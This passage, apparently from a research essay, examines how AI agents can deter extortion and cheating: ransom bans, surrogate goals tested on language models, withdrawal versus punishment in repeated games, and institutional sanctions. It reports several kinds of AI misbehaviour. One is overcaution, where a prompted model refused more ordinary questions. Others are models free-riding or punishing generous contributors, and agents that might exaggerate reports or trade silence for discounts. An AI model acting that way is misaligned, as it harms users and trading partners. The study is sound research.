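The two results may be compatible. New America's totals don't adjust for how many citizens each country has in dangerous places, so Americans might have suffered even more kidnappings under a softer policy. On the other hand, al-Qaeda's kidnappers in North Africa may have taken Europeans mainly because there were more of them nearby. Paying ransoms probably encourages kidnapping overall, but there is much less reason to think that a government protects its own citizens by refusing to pay, since kidnappers often take whoever they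 can find.

Refusing demands has also led extortionists to target other victims. When Argentina's government took a hard line with urban guerrillas in the 1970s, the guerrillas started kidnapping corporate executives. The companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

### Banning ransom payments

A government can try to make a victim's refusal to pay more believable by forbidding payment. In 1991 Italy passed a law to freeze the assets of kidnap victims and their close relatives. *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study of the Calabrian mafia and other kidnappers, concludes that the law explains little of the decline in kidnapping. Italy averaged 46 kidnappings a year from 1974 to 1984 and ten a year from 1985 to 1994, so most of the fall came before the law.

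Barbieri and Mete also think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991, despite the ban. Some magistrates had already been freezing assets at their own discretion before the ban, and families who felt betrayed looked for other ways to pay. Kidnappings grew longer on average while parliament was preparing the law and bringing it into force. Jenkins reports that Colombia also banned payments for a time, with little apparent effect.

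Britain is about to try something similar with ransomware. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* announced plans to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The stated aim is to discourage attacks by removing the money. The ban would apply to some of the organisations most likely to pay. In Sophos's survey, 72% of the local and state government organisations paid, more than in any other sector.

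However, Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government won't publish a full list of the infrastructure operators. A spokesperson did not respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Suppose a fifth of possible victims never pay because of the ban, and the rest pay 15% of the time. An attacker who can't tell them apart then has a 12% chance of payment, which is still above 1 in 11. The ban should work better for schools and hospitals, which anyone can recognise, provided attackers check who the victim is before they attack.

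If a payment ban covers only public bodies, attackers who can tell them from private companies may switch to the companies. StateScoop quoted a warning that this could happen under bans in American states. Extending the ban to everyone would remove that option, but victims might disobey. *Ransomware payment ban* (Horton, 2025) describes a survey in which private firms overwhelmingly supported a ban for the public sector, but most said they would defy one that applied to them.

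### Surrogate goals

A victim who refuses a threatener's demand still suffers the harm if the threatener carries out the threat. Surrogate goals, which Tobias Baumann described in 2017, are meant to make that harm fall on something unimportant. The owner gives the agent an extra goal, and the agent treats threats against that goal exactly as seriously as threats against what the owner really values.

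The restaurant's agent might care about stopping ScamCo from burning its own money. If spreading the rumours would cost ScamCo $100, the agent cares as much about preventing ScamCo from burning $100 as about preventing the rumours. ScamCo can then demand its fee by threatening to burn the money, and this threat is as likely to succeed as a threat to spread the rumours. If the agent refuses and ScamCo carries out the threat, ScamCo loses $100 and the restaurant is unharmed.

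In the earlier example, the fee is 10, the rumours cost ScamCo 1 and the restaurant 50, and the agent yields 20% of the time.

| Threat | Average gain to ScamCo | Average loss to the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading rumours | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 50 = 42 |
| Burning money | 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |

ScamCo does equally well either way, and the restaurant does much better with the surrogate goal. The same holds for any chance of yielding below 100%. The surrogate goal is therefore a safe Pareto improvement, a term from work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer for a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, without anyone having to predict how the bargaining will go. ScamCo has no reason to resist this change because it loses nothing, but it would have a reason to resist a policy of never paying.

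ScamCo also has no reason to switch to threatening to burn money. The owner could give it a reason by making the agent slightly less willing to yield to threats of rumours. But if ScamCo doesn't notice the surrogate goal, the agent will refuse real threats more often than its owner wants. ScamCo must also believe that the agent truly cares about burnt money, which is hard to prove for an LLM agent.

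### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios like the one with ScamCo, and corrected them by hand. Each scenario has three versions of the threat: to do real harm, to burn the same amount of money, or to do something pointless, such as spending it on pineapple pizzas. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as it gave in to the real one before it had that goal, and should ignore the pointless one.

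They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Three separate steps** break up the task. The model decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, rewrites it as the corresponding real threat, and then responds to the rewritten version in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals.
- **Three steps with a trained translator** work the same way, except that a model fine-tuned for the purpose does the rewriting.
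- **Fine-tuning** trains the model itself to answer surrogate threats as it would answer real ones.

The separate conversations matter because a model that knows the threat is harmless might be less willing to give in.

Before the main test, Oesterheld and colleagues had to change how the models bargained. Some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to follow. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Anyone could easily exploit such an agent by demanding money and threatening something harmless, such as baking a pizza. The researchers rewrote the instructions to get more varied responses and to discourage yielding to pointless threats, so the results don't show how models respond to extortion by default.

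Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, followed closely by the three-step method, while the simple prompt did far worse. With the three-step method, GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, on 69 scenarios, with the other 32 kept for testing.

An agent with this goal might also try to stop money from being burned when nobody is threatening anyone, for example by campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. Oesterheld and colleagues tested for this in 1,216 further scenarios. The three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the model could reason in writing first, and by more than 10 when it couldn't.

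The simple prompt sometimes made models worse at unrelated tasks too. Claude 3 Opus, unlike GPT-4, scored much lower on standard tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on these scores. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore favour the three-step method, which intervenes only when it detects a surrogate threat.

The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably detect and translate threats more reliably. More importantly, the models had no one to bargain with and could only give in or refuse. A real agent could also answer the rumours with advertisements of its own, though the equivalent response to burning money isn't obvious. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from an agent with a surrogate goal.

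### What surrogate goals leave unchanged

A surrogate goal makes threats less harmful when someone carries them out, but doesn't by itself make them rarer. In the table above, threatening the restaurant is worth 1.2 to ScamCo with or without the goal, and the restaurant still pays the fee one time in five.

Threats could even become more common. Spreading false rumours may get ScamCo sued, but burning its own money is legal, so switching to the surrogate threat would remove a risk that had been deterring it. People who have no way to harm the restaurant could now threaten it too, because anyone with $100 can burn the money. ScamCo might also pretend to burn the money while moving it to another account. The surrogate threat has to match the real one in legal risk, in who can carry it out and in how hard it is to fake, which is harder to arrange than matching the dollar amount.

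Data theft is an awkward case for a surrogate. Publishing stolen files takes almost no effort, so the surrogate would have to be just as easy to carry out, such as publishing a file of random characters. The agent would have to treat that as no less bad than a leak of its owner's medical records, and the owner would have to let the agent pay to prevent it. Publishing gibberish also wouldn't serve a gang that leaks files to frighten future victims, or a rival who wants the restaurant to suffer.

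Combining the surrogate goal with refusal would help more. If the agent yields only 5% of the time, ScamCo loses 0.45 on average by threatening it. If ScamCo threatens to burn money anyway, the restaurant loses 0.5 on average, compared with 48 if ScamCo threatened to spread rumours. Refusal deters threats, and the surrogate goal limits the damage from threateners who miscalculate.

### Punishing extortionists

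A readiness to punish can deter some threateners that refusal can't. If the target has a 15% chance of yielding, the threat is worth 0.65 to ScamCo, so a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 10 (an expected penalty of 1) would make it unprofitable. The rival restaurant gains 2 from the rumours even if nobody pays it. Refusal can't reduce that gain, so deterring the rival takes either a way to block the rumours or an expected penalty of more than 2.

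The history of kidnapping also supports deterrence by punishment. Jenkins concludes that what happens to the kidnappers matters more than whether governments make concessions. In the United States, families routinely paid ransoms, yet kidnapping stayed uncommon because the police usually caught the kidnappers and courts gave them long sentences. Barbieri and Mete attribute much of the decline in kidnapping in Italy to tougher law enforcement. At Luino, Italian forces killed an entire gang before it could carry out a planned kidnapping.

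A state did the punishing in all these cases. An agent could perhaps hurt ScamCo, which has a name, a business and customers, but it has little chance against a ransomware gang abroad. Most of the groups that target Britain with ransomware are based in Russia, according to the Cabinet Office. Britain has imposed sanctions on 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, and still considers the threat serious enough to need a payment ban. Punishment would not stop ScamCo's uncancellable program either, unless ScamCo had expected the punishment before setting the program up.

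Extortionists are easier to trace than saboteurs in one respect, because they have to contact the victim and collect the money. New America notes that negotiating a ransom can give governments information that helps them find the kidnappers. An agent does not need a disposition to punish extortionists to help trace them. It can keep the messages, record where a payment was supposed to go and report both to the police.

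Badly designed penalties can increase the harm to victims. *Evidence of marginal deterrence* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2015) studied Italian kidnappings from 1960 to 2012. Hostage deaths became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, and fell again after it also raised the penalty for murder. A kidnapper who already faces a very long sentence has less to lose by killing the hostage. Similarly, if the restaurant's agent retaliates as soon as it receives a threat, ScamCo has less reason to hold back the rumours. The agent would have to save most of its punishment until ScamCo carries out the threat, and by then the restaurant has already been harmed.

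The case for a punitive agent is therefore strongest against an extortionist that the agent can identify and hurt but that no court or marketplace can reach. This might describe a foreign company that trades with the restaurant through private messages, but it doesn't describe ScamCo if ScamCo operates in the same country as the restaurant, where a court can reach it.

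## Repeated dealings and groups: withdrawing cooperation or imposing sanctions

A supplier that extorts money from a restaurant also risks losing the restaurant's business. Even if no court can help, the restaurant's agent can buy elsewhere. This is withdrawal of cooperation, which means no longer giving benefits to a partner that cheated. Costly punishment goes further, because the agent gives up some of its own payoff to lower the partner's. If withdrawal deters cheating nearly as well as punishment does, an agent that deals with the same partners repeatedly has much less need to punish.

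### Two parties that keep trading

Game theorists study this question with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a shop's agent buys refurbished phones from a supplier's agent every week. The supplier can cheat by sending faulty phones, and the shop can cheat by claiming refunds on good ones. If both cooperate, each earns 3 that week. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. If neither cooperates, each earns 1 from the few phones they can check and pay for on the spot.

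A supplier that cheats gains 2 this week, because it earns 5 instead of 3. If the shop then withdraws for good, the supplier earns 1 instead of 3 in every later week. If the supplier weights next week's earnings by δ relative to this week's, the following week's by δ², and so on, its future losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ). These losses at least equal the gain from cheating when δ is at least 0.5. For a patient supplier, δ is roughly the chance that the two will still be trading next week, so withdrawal deters such a supplier if it thinks that chance is at least 50%.

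The shop has reason to carry out this threat, because once it expects the supplier to cheat, it earns more by not cooperating either. Friedman (1971) gave the general result in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Players who care enough about the future can sustain any outcome they all prefer to the single-round equilibrium by threatening to return to that equilibrium permanently.

Now suppose each side can also cheat and, in the same week, pay 1 to take 4 from the other. If the shop does both every week, the supplier can earn at most −3, so it loses 6 a week instead of 2. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once δ reaches 0.25, and no response available to the shop could deter a supplier with a lower δ. A supplier with a δ between 0.25 and 0.5 will cheat a shop that can only withdraw, but might not cheat one that punishes.

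The shop has to be willing to punish, though, and it loses 1 in each week of punishment. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows how to make the threat to punish credible by also penalising anyone who fails to carry it out. After any cheating, both players take the harshest action against each other for a set number of rounds and then cooperate again. If either holds back, the punishment starts over.

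In the phone example, one week of this punishment is enough. Both sides earn −4, which is 7 less than they would earn by cooperating. The supplier won't cheat if 7δ is at least 2, so δ must be at least about 0.29. Skipping the punishment would save the shop 1 but lead to another week of punishment, so the shop goes through with it if its own δ is at least 1/7. If a shared coin toss decides whether the punishment continues, the 0.29 threshold can fall to 0.25.

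So punishment can be credible in theory, but few owners would want an agent that responds to a bad delivery by making both sides lose. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, point out that players may agree to drop a punishment that hurts them both, which in many games limits how much cooperation they can sustain. Permanent withdrawal has the same weakness because both sides lose 2 a week. If the supplier can always persuade the shop to start afresh, the supplier loses nothing by cheating.

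The shop can avoid this problem by demanding amends, such as a week of free phones, before it cooperates again. The supplier then earns 0 that week and the shop earns 5, so the shop has no reason to forgive the supplier early.

| Response to cheating | Lowest δ at which it deters |
|---|---|
| Withdraw for one week | 1.00 |
| Insist on one week of amends | 0.67 |
| Withdraw for two weeks | 0.62 |
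| Withdraw for three weeks | 0.54 |
| Withdraw for good | 0.50 |
| One week of mutual punishment | 0.29 |
| Harshest punishment for good | 0.25 |

Three weeks of withdrawal deter nearly as many suppliers as permanent withdrawal, and do far less damage if the shop's accusation is wrong. If suppliers' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, permanent withdrawal would keep half of them honest and the harshest punishment would add another quarter, so a shop that refused to punish would fail to deter that extra quarter. In the original game, without the extra option, the shop would lose nothing by refusing to punish, because withdrawing cooperation is already the worst either side can do to the other.

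All these figures depend on neither side knowing when the trade will end. If both know which week is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate that week, so neither has a reason to cooperate the week before, and so on back to the first week, as in the chain-store paradox. An agent should therefore avoid announcing its final order.

### Cheats with other customers

The threshold of 0.5 also depends on the supplier earning only 1 a week after the shop drops it. If it can earn x a week elsewhere, δ must be at least 2/(5 − x). If x is 2, the threshold rises to 0.67. If x is 3, the supplier can replace the shop with an equally good customer, and withdrawal doesn't deter it at all. A seller who moves from one unsuspecting buyer to the next could earn 5 every time.

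This seriously limits withdrawal as a deterrent in online markets, where many buyers and sellers meet only once. Buyers' agents can lower x by sharing accurate warnings, so that a seller who cheats one buyer also loses business from the others.

Language models respond to such records. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models in single-round dilemmas against strangers with public scores from −5 to 5. The three reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones. For the other two, trained mainly to follow instructions, the gap was 37 points. When the models learned that their own choice would go on a public record, the reasoning models cooperated about 12 points more often and the others about 4.

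A good record can also attract cheats. When their choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes cheated strangers with a perfect score of 5 more often than those with a 4. An agent known to be completely trusting may therefore need its defences most when its partners' choices are private.

### Knowing when to withdraw

Withdrawal protects an agent only if the agent notices that its partner is taking advantage of it. Jung and colleagues tested this over 30 rounds with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models' partners were simple programs, some generous and some "extortionate". An extortionate program follows a rule that gives it most of the gains from cooperation, without making an explicit threat.

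The harsher of the two extortionate programs cooperated 69% of the time after both sides had cooperated, and 54% of the time after it had cheated a cooperating partner. It never cooperated right after its partner had cheated. In the long run, an agent that always cooperates with this program earns about 1.9 a round, while the program earns 3.7. If the agent never cooperates, both earn 1 a round.

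The three reasoning models cooperated on average 29 percentage points more often with generous partners than with extortionate ones, though one cooperated at nearly the same rate with both. Their games against extortionate partners tended to end near mutual defection. The instruction-following models barely adapted, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cooperated somewhat more with extortionate partners than with generous ones. An agent like that would be easy to exploit, regardless of what its owner had decided about punishment.

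The instructions worked much better with one added sentence reminding the model that the best choice for a single round may not bring the highest total score. The gap for Qwen3-8B, one of the reasoning models, rose from 53 to 80 points. The model kept cooperating with generous partners and quickly stopped cooperating with extortionate ones.

Jung and colleagues describe mutual defection under extortion as a failure of coordination. That description is fair when the partner is a fixed program, because refusing to cooperate lowers the agent's earnings by about 0.9 a round and can't change the program. But refusing also cuts the program's earnings from 3.7 to 1, which would give a partner that can learn, or whose owner watches the results, a strong reason to offer better terms.

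### People who could punish

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) had 104 people play 1,230 repeated games in pairs. After each round, there was a 75% chance of another. Players could do only one thing per round: cooperate, defect or punish. Cooperating meant paying 1 to give the partner 2, or 3 in another version. Defecting meant taking 1 from the partner, and punishing meant paying 1 to make the partner lose 4. In control sessions, players could only cooperate or defect.

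| | Cooperation without punishment | Cooperation with punishment | Share of choices that were punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner receives 2 | 21.2% | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| Partner receives 3 | 43.0% | 59.7% | 5.8% |

People cooperated more when punishment was possible, but their average earnings did not change significantly because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from cooperation. When cooperation gives the partner 2, each act adds 1 to the pair's total, so a rise of 31 percentage points in cooperation adds about 0.31 per choice. Each punishment destroys 5, so punishing 7.6% of the time removes 0.38. When the partner receives 3, the gain is about 0.33 and the loss 0.29.

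The people who earned most tended to punish least, and in the version where the partner received 2, the top five never punished. When a partner defected, high earners tended to defect in return, whereas low earners tended to punish, so the high earners weren't simply lucky in their partners. Punishment could also start a feud. In one game, a player punished a partner who had defected twice, and the exchange that followed left them with −20 and −14.

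This is good evidence that withdrawal serves an individual better than punishment when both are available, but weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody punished. High earners may have benefited from other people's readiness to punish, since cooperation was much rarer in the control sessions. An agent that never punishes might likewise do well partly because other agents punish.

The experiment also tested punishment where, in theory, it isn't needed. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent withdrawal sustains cooperation if δ is at least 0.67 when the partner receives 2, or at least 0.5 when the partner receives 3. The chance of another round was 0.75, above both thresholds. The results therefore provide little evidence about partners who expect less future business, whom only punishment could deter.

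### Groups, where withdrawal also hurts the innocent

In a group, an agent often can't withdraw cooperation from a cheat without also withdrawing it from everyone else. Economists study this problem with the public goods game. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens a round and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

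If all four give everything, each earns 32. If one keeps its tokens, it earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. A contributor could respond by keeping its own tokens next time. That would reduce the free-rider's earnings by 8, but it would do the same to each of the two remaining contributors. If those two also keep their tokens, everyone earns 20.

Players can aim punishment at one person. If a player can pay 1 token to take 3 from another, four such penalties cancel the free-rider's gain of 12 and cost the punishers 4 tokens in total.

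Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter made this kind of experiment famous. Teo (2026) recounts in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that people usually start by giving about half their tokens and then give less each round. When they can punish one another, they give 15.2 tokens in the final round instead of 3.0.

That is a much stronger case for punishment than the two-player game offers, but punishment greatly reduces earnings here too. Each token given adds 0.6 to the group's total earnings and each penalty removes 4, so one penalty cancels the benefit of nearly seven tokens. Dreber and colleagues list eight group experiments that measured average earnings. Punishment lowered them in four, including one by Fehr and Gächter, made no significant difference in three, and raised them in one. Dreber and colleagues acknowledge that longer games may favour punishment, because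 a group that has learned to cooperate seldom needs to punish anyone.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter found in 2008 that some people also punish those who give the most, and that this varies between societies. One explanation is that free-riders who have lost tokens take revenge on the cooperators they blame. Where this is common, people no longer learn to contribute from being punished.

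Some groups can exclude free-riders instead of punishing them. Suppose several shops' agents share reports about faulty suppliers. If any agent can read the reports, some will read without contributing, and the others can respond only by sharing less or by punishing them. If the system shows reports only to agents that have recently contributed one, free-riders get no reports. This is denial applied to a group, but it works only for benefits that the group can withhold. An agent that never reports fraud, for example, still gains from a marketplace where fraud is rare.

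### Language models with the power to sanction

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how much to contribute. In the group with sanctions, a copy could spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away. The table compares some of the models with people in a similar earlier experiment. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer out of 20.

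| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (at the end) | Close to zero (at the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

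The last three are reasoning models. Free-riding was common among them, though o3-mini at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so giving nothing would earn it the most. This suggests that compulsory sanctions might have changed its behaviour, but it could avoid optional ones by joining the other group.

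Llama and GPT-4o cooperated and hardly punished. GPT-4o earned the most, about 48 tokens a round out of a possible 52. The high-effort version of o3-mini punished almost as often as it rewarded and earned 37, less than the 40 it would have earned if no copy had contributed or punished. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran that version and o1-preview only once each, and all the models are old by current standards. Each group contained only copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do among free-riders.

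Teo found that being able to punish made some models cooperate less. The experiment used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family, in groups of four over ten rounds. Final contributions were between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens lower when the models could punish, whereas people's were about 12 tokens higher.

Three of the six model sizes punished the members who gave more, and two of those did so even in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to avenge. Being punished in one round was almost unrelated to punishing others in the next, so revenge probably does not explain these punishments. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly punished low contributors more.

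Teo cautions that the choice of targets changed with the model's size and the wording of the instructions. The software also counted any answer it couldn't read as no punishment. The result supports testing an agent before giving it the power to sanction, but it is weak evidence about how today's much larger models would use that power.

Punishment worked much better in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025), but the agents had instructions about whom to punish. Eight Llama-3-70B agents met for meals in groups of four and split the bill, so each had an incentive to order the expensive dish. "Reluctant cooperators" ordered it until someone punished them. "Easy-going cooperators" always ordered the cheap dish and never punished. "Cooperator-punishers" punished anyone who ordered the expensive dish, and "moralists" also punished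 those who failed to punish. After each meal, agents could copy the strategy of another agent that was doing better.

When the model itself set the losses from punishment, reluctant cooperators took over. When the rules made the target of a punishment lose three or six times as much as the punisher, reluctant cooperators disappeared and the punishing strategies spread. The simulation had only six runs of ten meals each, and Warnakulasuriya and colleagues call the results preliminary. Agents also couldn't refuse to eat with a cheat, so the simulation couldn't show whether withdrawing cooperation would have worked as well.

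The moralists are a problem for an agent that relies on denial, because they punish cooperators that don't punish others, even those that have cheated nobody. The simulation builds on a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, whose title says that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or Anything Else)". Sellers' agents could keep prices high in the same way, by punishing every agent that offered a discount and every agent that tolerated one.

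LLM agents may penalise partners in order to influence their later behaviour. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied agents running on Google's Gemini that repeatedly bid for a shared resource or chose how much to produce. According to their analysis of the agents' written reasoning, the agents stopped giving weight to joint earnings almost as soon as a partner broke the cooperative pattern. They stopped penalising partners in the last round because it could no longer influence anyone, whereas a vengeful agent would have continued. But at least one set of instructions told the agents to punish exploitation, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have punished partners without being told to.

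The Cooperative AI Foundation cautions that current agents aren't very strategic, so an agent in experiments like these may cooperate only because it hasn't worked out how to profit from cheating. A more capable agent might behave quite differently in the same game.

### Leaving sanctions to institutions

Withdrawing cooperation does little to deter cheats who can easily find new partners, and in a group it also hurts members who didn't cheat. Punishment can work better in both situations, but the harmed agent doesn't have to impose it. The agent could block the attack, leave the deal and report what happened, while a marketplace, a court or its owner decides on any penalty.

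In the phone sale, the buyer's agent would find the fault, refuse to pay, and send the marketplace the listing, the photographs and the messages. The marketplace would hear the seller's side and could then close the seller's account or keep a deposit. This requires the agent to be observant and honest, but not to want the seller to suffer.

A marketplace can also use deposits to deter sellers who would cheat despite the threat of a trading partner withdrawing or punishing them later. With the payoffs above, a seller who never expects to return gains 2 by cheating. Suppose sellers leave a deposit of F, which they lose if caught, and the marketplace catches a share r of cheats. Cheating stops being worthwhile when rF is at least 2, so a deposit of 4 is enough if the marketplace catches half of them. The seller's δ makes no difference, because the marketplace already has the money.

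A single authority can also keep the total penalty in proportion to the offense. If 50 buyers' agents spot the same false listing and each makes sham offers that cost the seller $50, the seller loses $2,500 for a lie that might have gained $150. A marketplace can instead treat the 50 reports as one case.

These arrangements depend on tools outside the agents. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe several in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a paper that the Cooperative AI Foundation cites when it says that external infrastructure will be important for safe interactions. Three of them matter most here:

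- Identity systems can tie an agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. Without them, a seller whose account the marketplace closes can return under a new name, and warnings about the old name are useless.
- Incident reporting gives agents and people a channel for telling the right authority about harmful behaviour.
- Rollbacks undo an agent's actions where possible, for example by reversing a fraudulent payment.

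Reporting deters cheating only if someone reads the reports and acts on them quickly enough. In the simulated *BazaarBench* market, cheating was profitable even though buyers could rate and report sellers.

Reporting is also a small public good. The agent that files a report spends time on it, while most of the benefit goes to the seller's next customers. A marketplace can solve this fairly easily by making reports automatic when an inspection fails, or by paying a small reward for accurate ones. Getting agents to report is much easier than getting them to punish, because a report takes little effort and rarely starts a feud.

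### Does this only move the punishment elsewhere?

One objection is that this arrangement still relies on punishment. The seller behaves because the marketplace may take its deposit, and the buyer's agent looks harmless only because the marketplace makes the threats for it.

That is largely true, so if an agent does well without punishing on a strictly policed marketplace, its success doesn't show that denial alone deters sellers. But when the marketplace punishes instead of the agent, the penalty can follow a written rule with a maximum, the seller can appeal, and people can change the rule without retraining millions of agents. And if training an agent to punish does risk making it spiteful, developers would have to take that risk with far fewer agents.

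Some risk remains, because marketplaces are likely to use AI systems to judge some complaints, and a system that closes accounts all day might learn to be harsh. But that system could do a narrow job under close supervision, with no stake in the dispute, whereas a buyer's agent would be judging a seller who had just cheated its owner.

Agents can also misuse reports to punish or pressure sellers. An agent might exaggerate a fault to get a seller banned, or offer to keep quiet in return for a discount, which is close to extortion. A developer could therefore require an agent to report only what it can document and never to bargain over whether to report. The agent should file the same report whether the seller apologises, argues or offers a refund, except that it should mention any refund.

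Institutions also have their own interests. A marketplace that earns commission from a large seller may ignore complaints about it, and one that can exclude any agent has a lot of power over honest traders too. Independent appeals and competition between marketplaces would help. If a marketplace cheats its users, they need a court or regulator with authority over it.

### Where no authority exists

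In some disputes, the victim has nobody to report to, or nobody who can act. Two companies' agents may deal through private messages across a border. A payment may be impossible to reverse. A $5 loss may be too small for any court, even if the same cheat inflicts it on a million people. A ransomware gang may operate from a country that won't arrest its members.

An agent can sometimes arrange a deal so that it needs less protection. Suppose it is buying $10,000 worth of phones from a supplier abroad. Paying in advance would let the supplier take the whole sum. If the agent instead pays $1,000 at a time and inspects each batch before ordering the next, the supplier can take at most $1,000, and a supplier that cheated early would lose the profit on later batches. The last batch is the least secure, unless the supplier hopes for another order, so the agent should make that batch small or pay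 for it on delivery.

Agents can also set up an authority themselves. Two traders who share no court can agree on an inspector and leave deposits with a third party before they trade. The Cooperative AI Foundation lists the ability to propose and support new institutions among the properties of agents. In the experiment that *Corrupted by Reasoning* adapted, many people first chose the group without sanctions but moved to the group with sanctions as the game went on. Agents might be just as willing to join an institution once they see that it works, though o1-mini mostly stayed out of the group with sanctions.

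That leaves partners who won't accept any such terms, can easily find other customers, and expect too little future business for withdrawal to deter them. If the agent can identify such a partner and knows how to hurt it, the threat of punishment might add some deterrence. The agent could pass the evidence to its owner, who might sue, cancel other contracts or warn the rest of the industry. The partner would still have a reason to fear retaliation, but a person would decide each time whether to retaliate. This is slow and unsuitable for thousands of small disputes, but the owner can usually afford to take the loss in those.

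An AI system that nobody controls has no owner to sue and may have no deposit to lose. Other agents can refuse to deal with it, but that deters it only if it needs something from them. If it doesn't, they have to rely on keeping it out.

Governments are in the hardest position, because no authority above them can reliably punish a powerful state. They can suspend trade or leave an agreement. But if a rival breaks an AI treaty, the states that feel threatened by the breach have to judge the evidence and impose the penalty themselves, and the accused state may retaliate.
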